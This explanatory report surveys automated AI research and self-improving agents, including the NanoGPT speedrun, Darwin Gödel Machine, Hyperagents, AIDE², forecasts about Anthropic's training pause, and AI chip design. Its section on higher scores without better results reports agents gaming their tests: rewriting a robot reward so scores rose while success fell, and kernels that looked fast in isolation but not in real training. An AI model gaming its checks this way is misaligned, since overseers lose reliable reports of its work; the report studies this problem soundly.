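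The more worrying implication for automated research is that small tests could reject important innovations. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important innovation may look modest in a small model, and that some might even make the small model worse. An agent that keeps only changes that help within five minutes would discard the ones that make it worse.

### When better algorithms stop helping

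Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the growth of compute doesn't explain. In the simplest version, capability is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Doubling either one doubles capability. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

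In this model, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, just as in the simple model. Raising *A* further to 1,000 changes nothing, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 100. With compute fixed, better algorithms can never raise capability above *T*².

At that ceiling, the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms drops from 1 to 0, which breaks the software loop. AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but the next model would be no more capable and so no better at research. The elasticity with respect to compute rises from 1 to 2. If *A* is already 1,000, doubling *T* from 100 to 200 raises capability from 10,000 to 40,000. Adding chips makes the unused algorithms useful, so progress in software would depend heavily on progress in hardware.

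Cunningham and colleagues also reply that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount of compute, and a company short of compute could not have tested methods meant for much larger runs. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, research might turn to getting more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change, and it would allow rapid self-improvement even though past progress depended on scale.

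A project that has held its scale fixed for years is a better test than the history of frontier models. That history can't settle the question because compute grew throughout.

### The NanoGPT speedrun as a test bed

The NanoGPT speedrun started from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Its target and hardware have stayed the same, so the 31-fold speed-up since May 2024 did not come from larger runs.

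The speedrun owes much to research done elsewhere. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, substantially adapted ideas for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6-fold. For example, one contributor cut training time by about 30 percent mainly by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing attention mechanisms. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, but a third of the later ones did.

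METR cites one estimate that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since the original GPT-2 in 2019, and another that it has become about 75 times cheaper. The first estimate includes gains from running the same arithmetic faster, for instance with less precise numbers. Both imply that the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which is close to Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale rate and well below their rate for the frontier.

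So research at a fixed small scale has kept producing improvements, though more slowly. In the min(*A*, *T*) model, reaching a fixed capability *C* takes at least √*C* units of compute, so a speedrun should eventually stall. There is little sign of that yet. METR found that the human effort needed for each 1 percent improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This result fits the reply about directed research, but it covers only one doubling of speed, and METR doubts that the pattern holds over a wider range.

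METR's estimates of human effort also give a rough cost for transfer by reuse. Until about the 19th record, contributors mostly imported known techniques, and each 1 percent improvement cost around $200 of labour, compared with about $2,500 afterwards. Across the records, an invented change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1 percent improvement as a copied one. These figures leave out the work of the people who first developed the copied techniques. They also rest partly on a language model's estimates of how long each change took, which METR calibrated against interviews with only two contributors.

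The best evidence of transfer in the other direction is Muon, an optimiser that a contributor introduced in the third record. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models at the frontier scale, later adopted it. This shows that a discovery from a very small run can also work in a far larger one. We can't infer how often this happens, since Muon is the only breakthrough METR identifies among 77 records, and we can't infer from adoption alone how much compute Muon saves in a large run.

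METR warns that training a model with 124 million weights is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion, which often has another architecture. It expects methods whose benefit grows with scale to carry over to large models, but not tricks that help only small ones. The public record also omits failed attempts, so the success rate of ideas is unknown. Pre-training is only one part of AI development, so METR suggests separate benchmarks for the other parts.

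### What agents contributed to the speedrun

In its July test of unaided agents, METR gave each agent 32 chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes they would accept into the official code. The maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time when the goal is to reach a fixed loss, but it depends so closely on the exact target that it would be of little use elsewhere. The maintainer preferred GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which the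 agent developed after measuring how long each step took.

The agents mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them combinations of a few numbers. The maintainer described such changes as "less useful for helping out on other models", whereas people more often changed the architecture or the way the system runs. This is one expert's judgement of one codebase, and nobody tested the changes on a larger model. Still, it suggests that the agents' measured speed-up overstates what they would have added to a frontier run.

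The expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement, also depends on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1 percent improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 in METR's main estimate to $120, and GPT-5.5's would fall from $2,300 to $160. If people needed $10,000, the horizons would rise to $14,400 for Opus 4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5. The ranking of the two models also changes, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead at the lowest cost and behind at the other two.

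Cunningham and colleagues use the same experiment to judge a link between inference efficiency and training. More efficient inference lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve training. A better-trained model can then improve inference further. In their equations, this cycle adds to the main software loop, so it could produce self-sustaining acceleration even if the main loop were too weak alone. But its strength depends on how much more agents achieve when they can do more work. In METR's runs, returns flattened once spending reached the low thousands of dollars, so they conclude that the cycle is currently weak.

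In most of METR's agent runs, experiments accounted for around 70 to 90 percent of the cost, so even free inference would have reduced the total by no more than about 30 percent. But METR thinks its agents used the chips wastefully, and a better setup might change the proportions.

### Agents' findings on a larger model

According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the changes that shortened Karpathy's training run by about 11 percent carried over from a 12-layer version of his nanochat model, where the agent had found them, to a 24-layer version. If the model's width grew in proportion to its depth, as is usual, the larger version had about eight times as many weights in its layers.

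An eightfold step is small compared with the distance to a frontier model. The test also measured the changes as a group, so some may have lost their benefit on the larger model while others gained. A fuller experiment would test each change at several model sizes to see whether its saving grows, shrinks or stays constant. A steady trend over three or four sizes would give some basis for predicting the change's effect at the next size.

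The five-minute time limit makes some findings unlikely to transfer. adlrocha describes a session of 10.5 hours on one H100 chip in which an agent improved the model's score by 2.82 percent. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Smaller batches allow more adjustments in the time available, which may matter much less in a run lasting weeks. The agent also found that one group of weights lacked regularisation, a standard way to keep weights from growing too large, which people had overlooked for months. Fixing an oversight like this seems more likely to help at other sizes, although the session did not test that.

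Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to use the method anyway. Fortune reports that his program had only 630 lines of code to work on and that he acknowledged the task is "a lot more complex at scale". He proposes having groups of agents tune small models, with researchers then testing the most promising ideas on successively larger ones. This would catch small-scale gains that fade as models grow. It would miss ideas that look useless in the smallest model but help larger ones, unless researchers also tested some of the apparent failures at larger scales. Each larger test also takes more compute, which could become the bottleneck.

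### Anthropic's delayed training run

In an unusual case, Anthropic paused large-scale pre-training in November 2026 but continued smaller-scale research. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The delay was to last six weeks or more, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

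The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the loss of six weeks to have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the loss delays these capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. That is about 6 percent of the six weeks, so AI development in the model makes up nearly all the lost time.

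Lifland's post doesn't set out the calculation, but it notes that research and development continue during the delay. The group's other work helps explain why this matters so much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to study a different measure, a waiting period before a company may use each new model for its own research. The estimated effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. If the same holds here, Anthropic's researchers lose only the extra help that the next model would have given them. For example, if lacking that model slowed progress by 6 percent for 42 days, the loss would be about two and a half days.

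Post-training may also substitute for a new pre-training run. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pre-trained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect this milestone in 2027, and define it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If post-training today's models is enough to reach it, the date of the next large run matters much less.

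A short delay also does little harm if discoveries made in the meantime can still be used later. Larsen and colleagues argue that under a limit on pre-training, companies would keep finding better algorithms, and that a company that later dropped the limit could catch up quickly. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could start its January run with six more weeks of findings from small experiments. It would get its model later, but the model would be better than one trained in November.

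The group's estimates for other measures show that a restriction's effect depends heavily on what research continues. Lifland expects a 14-day waiting period for every new model to delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Both restrictions are lasting, so they should have larger effects than a single pause. But they also act directly on the AI researchers or their experiments, which the training delay leaves largely in place.

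In the min(*A*, *T*) model, better small-scale research would not make up for a missing large run if algorithms were already at the ceiling. If dangerous capabilities required that run and nothing could shorten the later steps, they would arrive the full six weeks late. Gundlach and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a delay of more than two or three days, because developers may learn the value of some methods only by training at full scale. Muon and the successful post-training of existing models are reasons to expect a delay much shorter than six weeks.

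## Agents that rewrite their own code, tested on new tasks

An agent's scaffold is a program, so an agent that can improve training code can also try to improve its own code or another agent's. Systems that do this use much the same cycle as AlphaEvolve, but they change and score an agent scaffold. A version that does well on test tasks becomes a starting point for further changes. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) described an early example, a single agent that solved coding problems and edited its own code.

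*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) proposes four criteria for such systems: a target that people can inspect, something that modifies it, feedback that selects among the modifications, and a process that continues from the result. A system can meet all four without getting better at improving itself. An agent could learn to write better poems, for example, without getting better at editing its own code. For a coding agent, task skill and self-improvement skill overlap because editing a scaffold is a coding task.

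### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding problems.

The first agent was deliberately simple, with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the logs of its earlier attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The new agent entered the archive if it still ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent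 had some chance of selection.

The first agent solved 20 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real Python software problems, and the best agent solved 50 percent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to edit particular lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a substantial amount in model fees.

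Keeping weak agents was useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always edited the latest working version, a single bad change made later improvements harder.

In another comparison, the unchanged first agent edited the coding agents throughout the run, and their progress tapered off quickly. This is evidence that the evolved agents were better at improving coding agents as well as at solving the test problems, though both tasks were coding.

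Zhang and colleagues also tested each finished agent on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a gain about 89 percent as large as the one from a search on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, a gain about 15 percent as large as the one from a direct search. If that test used 200 tasks, as the tests with other models did, this agent solved nine more tasks than the initial agent. Transfer between programming languages was more even. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on all of them.

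These tests show that an agent that is better at some coding tasks is often better at others. They don't measure whether it would be better at improving agents for a different kind of work.

Even within coding, an agent's high score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues call this the mismatch between performance and "metaproductivity", an agent's potential for further self-improvement. They therefore propose a metric based on the scores of an agent's descendants.

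### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit all of its own improvement procedure. People had written the step that turned an agent's logs into a proposal for the next feature, and had designed it for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program, including the meta agent's own code. The base model, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

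The first hyperagent was even simpler than the first Darwin Gödel Machine. Its task agent called a model once and returned the answer, and its meta agent had a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. Zhang and colleagues ran the system five times for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot.

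The median accuracy on papers rose from zero to 0.71, and the median robot score from 0.06 to 0.37. When the first meta agent made all the changes, the medians reached only zero and 0.21. The zeros exaggerate the improvement, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format, while a coin flip would get half the papers right. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the two tasks scored 0.59 and 0.35, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents. So the editable procedure did about as well without needing people to customise it.

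Each run used about 83.6 million tokens (units of text), 33 million to make the changes and the rest to test them.

### Moving an improvement procedure to a new field

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the procedure learned on papers and robots would help with grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent to separate what it had already learned from what it might learn during the test. They let it produce up to 50 new task agents and measured how much the best one improved on the starting agent.

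The first meta agent achieved a median gain of zero, while hyperagents from the earlier runs achieved 0.63. To find out which part of the hyperagents was responsible, Zhang and colleagues transferred the two parts separately. The learned meta agent alone achieved 0.62, and the learned task agent alone achieved 0.10. Meta agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine achieved no gain when transferred to mathematics.

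This is the clearest experiment so far on whether skill at improving carries over to new tasks. Only the acquired procedure differed between the two conditions, and the new task was of a different kind, so the experiment meets the main requirement for a test of transfer. The five runs with only the learned meta agent gained between 0.55 and 0.66, whereas the five with neither learned part gained at most 0.13.

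But the meta agents may have learned something quite basic. The starting grader again scored zero because its output was in the wrong format. There are four possible grades, so even random answers in the right format would score about 0.25. Part of the large gain therefore came from fixing the format, which the first meta agent usually failed to do in 50 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to two additions that the hyperagents had made to their own code. One recorded the scores of successive versions and calculated whether they were improving. The other stored notes for later rounds, for example that version 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly and that version 64 was better balanced. Such tools are useful in almost any field, which helps explain why they transferred. But a programmer could have supplied them at the start. Comparing the hyperagents with a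 meta agent that had a log and notebook built by programmers, rather than one with neither, would show how much of the advantage depended on learning.

The head start also did not clearly improve the final result. After 200 rounds of self-editing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 on mathematics grading and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Based on the published figures for token use, 200 rounds of grading take roughly 88 million tokens and 50 rounds take 22 million. The earlier run that produced the learned procedure took another 83.6 million, so on a single new task the transfer used more tokens than it saved. It would save tokens overall only if people reused the procedure on two or more tasks, and they would need still more tasks if the inexperienced hyperagents had reached their final level well before round 200.

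A run that started from a good grader had much less room to improve. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, scored 0.561 on the full benchmark, and a transferred meta agent raised this to 0.601 after 200 rounds. Starting from this grader avoids the problem with the output format, but without a run that paired it with the initial meta agent, we can't tell how much the earlier experience contributed.

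In *AEvo*, a meta agent also reads the record of past attempts and edits the procedure for proposing new ones. The system beat the strongest comparable evolutionary method by 26 percent on agent and reasoning benchmarks. That figure measures the value of making the procedure editable, not how well the procedure transfers to another field.

### AIDE²

The company Weco announced AIDE² in July 2026. Its agents do a narrow form of AI research, repeatedly changing a program to raise a score. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves programs for a set of tasks, while in the outer loop another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

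The inner agent began as a pared-down version of AIDE, Weco's earlier research agent, and ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent ran on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 and used a scaffold that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The test tasks covered machine learning, algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and the design of agent scaffolds. Every version had the same dollar budget for each task, so none could win by spending more. The inner agent received one set of scores while it worked, and the outer loop graded its final programs on separate data withheld from the inner agent.

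Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while Weco's own agent scored 0.749. The system kept only two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

The first agent always worked on its best program so far. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, divided its effort among five strategies, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites, and every five steps it tried a different strategy on the best program. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made the prompts up to about 50 times shorter, and added reminders of recurring errors when many programs failed. Weco's staff might well have made these changes themselves, and the changes probably explain more of the gain than any new insight into AI research does.

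Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. ALE-Bench contains combinatorial programming problems, and MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions. In FML-Bench, agents try to improve real research code. For WeatherBench 2, the agents rewrote the core of a physics-based weather model. The ranges in the table are one standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary by chance.

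| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| After 47 rewrites | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| After 85 rewrites | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Weco's own agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

AIDE₈₅ beat the first agent on all four. It clearly beat Weco's agent only on ALE-Bench. The two were practically tied on FML-Bench and close on MLE-Bench.

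ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench contain new problems of familiar kinds. Weather forecasting was new to the search, and the result there is impressive, but it rests on one task with three attempts per agent. Both evolved agents found much the same improvement every time, while the first agent and Weco's agent each found something comparable at most once. The evolved agents were therefore more reliable at finding a solution that the others could sometimes reach. In the weather task, the agents still had a program to edit and a score to raise. They did not have to choose a research problem or decide what to measure, so even this test covers only part of AI research.

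Shorter prompts gave the evolved agents more attempts on the benchmarks that limited spending. That doesn't explain their gain on FML-Bench, where every agent had the same 100 steps. However, five of the first agent's 54 runs on FML-Bench ended early because its prompts became too long for the model, which accounts for some of the difference but probably not most of it.

### Whether the improved agent makes a better improver

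In the main AIDE² run, Weco's own agent did all the rewriting. The agents it improved never took over its job, so the run could not show improvement feeding back into the outer loop.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They started from AIDE₄₇, the best agent after the first 50 steps, and ran the outer loop for another 50 steps. AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting in three runs, and Weco's agent did it in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. AIDE₄₇ reached its final range after about 20 steps and Weco's agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much to establish that AIDE₄₇ was faster.

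The result is inconclusive rather than negative. An agent that the system had improved did not noticeably fail in the outer loop, and it might be modestly faster. But self-sustaining acceleration would require each new improver to be better than the last, not merely equal to it.

The final grades also suggest that the gains were levelling off. The main run ended at 0.778, and both groups in the ignition test ended within 0.004 of that. On the held-out benchmarks, the later rewrites helped clearly only on ALE-Bench. The limit could come from Gemini 3 Flash, the test tasks or the outer agents' ideas. Longer runs that varied one of these at a time would help identify the cause.

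### With a new base model

None of the three systems trained its base model. Zhang and colleagues left this to future work because training is expensive. All the measured gains therefore came from changes to scaffolds, and how much they contribute to the wider software loop depends partly on whether they last when the base model is replaced with a better one.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the improvements carried over to other models. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved agent solved 33 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 23 percent for the first agent. The difference was much larger with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent and the first agent 19 percent. The first agent's design had apparently kept the newer model from using much of its ability, since that agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

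The results for AIDE² were less uniform. With a budget of $20 per run, AIDE₈₅ had a higher average score than the first agent with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the evolved scaffold, while the much stronger Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and Fable 5 did about equally well with either scaffold. Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold on some tasks, so part of the gain from one round of scaffold research may disappear with the next model.

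Some systems, such as Live-SWE-agent, which Ren and colleagues describe, rewrite their tools while they solve a software problem. Such an agent can fit its tools to a new model without a long search beforehand, but it has less opportunity to test each change.

### Research experience carried between tasks

An agent can also carry over what it learned from experiments without changing its code. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, built on the idea behind Karpathy's autoresearch. Its agents worked on six machine-learning tasks, including image classification and training a small language model. They kept notes on each task, on each family of related tasks and on research in general. The comparison agents had the same 40 attempts per task but no shared memory.

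Memory clearly helped on four tasks, made almost no difference on the language model, and made the result worse on a task about plant diseases. The notes show that the agents learned on one image task to check for delays in loading data before changing the model, and did the same on another. The notes also show that on the language model, the agents learned to enlarge the model first and then relax the settings that restrain its learning. They carried this order over to image classification but relaxed a different setting.

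This is closer to the transfer of research skill than a better file editor is, because the lessons were about what to try and in what order. But Jaiswal calls the results preliminary, and the tasks were small. If each attempt trained one model for the full ten minutes allowed, both conditions together would take about 80 hours of training. Repeating the comparison several times would take fairly little compute, and it would show whether the one failure happened by chance or because earlier lessons led the agent to worse choices.

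### Higher scores without better results

A system that keeps whatever scores highest can also learn to exploit its test. In Jaiswal's experiments with simulated robots, an agent changed the reward for inserting a plug so that the robot pushed deeper. The reward rose, but the robot succeeded less often. On a task of picking up a nut, high success rates during training did not carry over to the final test.

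Srikanth and colleagues measured this problem directly with kernel tasks, which were not used in the search. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete training program for a language or vision model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel seemed more than 2 percent faster alone but, in the training program, lost over half of that speed-up or crashed.

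The first agent did this in 55 percent of 38 cases, AIDE₈₅ in 32 percent and Weco's agent in 39 percent. The improvement over the first agent is substantial, but AIDE₈₅ and Weco's agent differ by only three cases. A kernel can also fail this test without any attempt to cheat, for instance if it is fast only for the input size used in the isolated measurement. Whatever the cause, the rate matters for transfer between loops because in almost a third of cases, even the best agent's kernels brought little or no benefit to the training run they were supposed to speed up.

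Hidden test data reduced the problem in the outer loop. About a quarter of the graded AIDE² rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best agent on the scores that the inner agent could see. A system that relied on those scores would have kept those rewrites. In one case, the outer agent found that a scoring program crashed on every test whenever one test failed, and it repaired the program instead of exploiting the fault.

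### The cost of checking improvements

Proposing a change often takes fewer resources than testing whether it helps. Testing used about 60 percent of the tokens in the *Hyperagents* runs, and Srikanth and colleagues report that it also used the most resources in AIDE².

Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of test attempts needed to detect it. Suppose two versions of an agent each solve about half their test tasks, and each makes *n* independent attempts. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is then about √(0.5/*n*). With 200 attempts each, this is 5 percentage points, so a true gain of 10 points is twice the standard error. For a gain of 2 points to be twice the standard error, each version needs 5,000 attempts. Testing both versions on the same tasks somewhat reduces the number of attempts needed, but that number still quadruples when the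 gain halves.

Self-improvement could therefore slow down even if agents kept finding good ideas, because confirming each idea would take more and more compute. The seven accepted AIDE² rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so some accepted rewrites may have scored higher only by chance. A false improvement does lasting harm in this design, because the outer agent builds every later change on it.

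Testing whether one agent is a better improver than another costs far more, because each data point requires a complete search. The six runs of the ignition test needed about 300 rewrites, three times as many as the main run, and still gave no clear answer. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many runs. A full test on held-out benchmarks can add as much as $875 per agent at the published limits for ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, excluding FML-Bench.

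The Darwin Gödel Machine saved money by testing in stages. In the SWE-bench runs, each new agent first tried 10 tasks. Those that could still edit code went on to a total of 60, and only the strongest attempted 200. This works well for rejecting broken agents but doesn't make comparing two good ones much cheaper.

A fixed test also limits how far an agent can improve. Cambridge ML Systems Lab's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares such an agent to a student who studies only for one exam and stops improving after a perfect score. The lab's Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore improves the evaluators along with the agents. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that the evaluator stays fixed during each phase so that scores remain comparable. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace the current one if it does better on trusted examples with known answers.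 The system then discards the old scores.

AI judges accepted the system's research papers 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as those of earlier self-improving agents. But if the writer and the judge miss similar flaws, both could appear to improve while the papers get no better. The trusted examples guard against this only for the kinds of work they cover. They are easier to collect for mathematical proofs, which experts can grade, than for decisions about which research to pursue.

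## From AI models to chip design

Most of a chip design is code, so AI that improves programs might also improve chips. Software tools can test much of this code before anyone builds the chip. But a better design helps AI research only after a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them.

### How companies make a chip

Engineers usually judge a chip design by its power, performance and area, or PPA. Power is the electricity the chip uses, performance is how much work it does per second, and area is how much silicon it takes up. A smaller design lets a factory cut more chips from each wafer. Improving one measure often worsens another. For example, engineers can often make a circuit faster by adding transistors, which take up space and use more power. A single percentage improvement in PPA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure improved.

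The design work usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). It begins with the architecture. Architects decide which arithmetic units and memories the chip will have and how data will move between them, and they compare the options by simulating the programs the chip should run. This can take weeks or months.

AI has also begun to propose chip architectures. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes a processor called Frostbite. In tests before manufacture, it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that carries out instructions in the order the program lists them. Its advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning. A manufactured chip could perform differently.

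Next, engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, often in the language SystemVerilog. This code describes what the circuits store and calculate in each clock cycle. A synthesis program then translates it into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits. Writing the code for a large chip takes a team many months, but synthesising one block often takes only hours and gives an early estimate of its power, performance and area (PPA). A language model can therefore try many versions of a block.

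Verification, which largely overlaps with coding, checks that the code does what the specification requires. Engineers simulate the design on test inputs and use formal tools to prove that certain errors can't occur. When AI rewrites an existing circuit, these tools can compare the new version with the old one. An entirely new circuit has no old version to match, so the check depends on the quality of the specification and the tests. A serious error found only after manufacture can delay the chip by months, because the factory may have to make it again.

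Architect Labs, a startup, announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks. Two people wrote the architectural specification. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Running on an FPGA is good evidence that the logic works, but the team has not done the physical design and manufacture that a dedicated chip would need.

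In physical layout, engineers decide where each component goes and how the wires connect them. They usually start by placing the macros, which are large blocks such as memories. Place-and-route software then positions the standard cells, adds the wires and estimates the final PPA. AI can do some of the placement. *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, credits Google's AlphaChip with shortening layout planning from months to hours. Once the layout has passed its checks, the company sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

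Fabrication takes months because the factory builds each chip in many successive layers. Engineers then test the first samples. AI can help them analyse faults, but this doesn't speed up fabrication. Installation adds the circuit boards, racks, cooling and network, along with further testing under realistic loads. The new chip also needs kernels, which AI already helps to write. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes the company's first chip, Jalapeño. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to add support for three models that weren't in the original plan, and had them running well on the chip in two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts.

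### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published the method behind AlphaChip in the journal *Nature* in 2021. It uses reinforcement learning to place macros. The input is a netlist, which lists the chip's components and the connections between them. AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and puts the macros on it one at a time. A conventional program then positions groups of standard cells, and AlphaChip receives the reward

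*R* = −(*W* + λ*D* + γ*C*).

Here *W* is the estimated length of the wires, *D* is how densely the components are packed, and *C* is congestion, which is high where too many wires run through the same space. The constants λ and γ set how much density and congestion count. Training makes layouts with a higher reward more likely.

AlphaChip receives this reward only after placing every macro, so it needs many attempts to learn which placements were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises this inefficiency and notes that the reward doesn't directly measure power delivery and electrical characteristics, which affect the quality of a layout. The paper favours learning a reward from layouts by human experts.

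Every TPU generation since 2020 has included AlphaChip layouts, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Another seven went into Axion, a general-purpose processor. The paper also reports that AlphaChip's advantage over human experts grew with each TPU generation.

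Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip is better than older methods. An internal Google study in 2022 found that simulated annealing did better. This decades-old method makes random changes to a layout and keeps every change that helps. It also accepts some harmful ones, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck. Google declined to publish the study after an internal committee decided that the experiments didn't support its conclusions. Igor Markov, who co-wrote the study, later published a critique of the *Nature* paper.

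In 2023, a university team also found that annealing did better than AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues replied that the team had not run AlphaChip properly. They said it had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chip blocks, and had stopped training too early. It had also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, half as many graphics processors, and older manufacturing technologies than Google's. *Nature* investigated the original paper, concluded that little needed correcting, and published an addendum in 2024.

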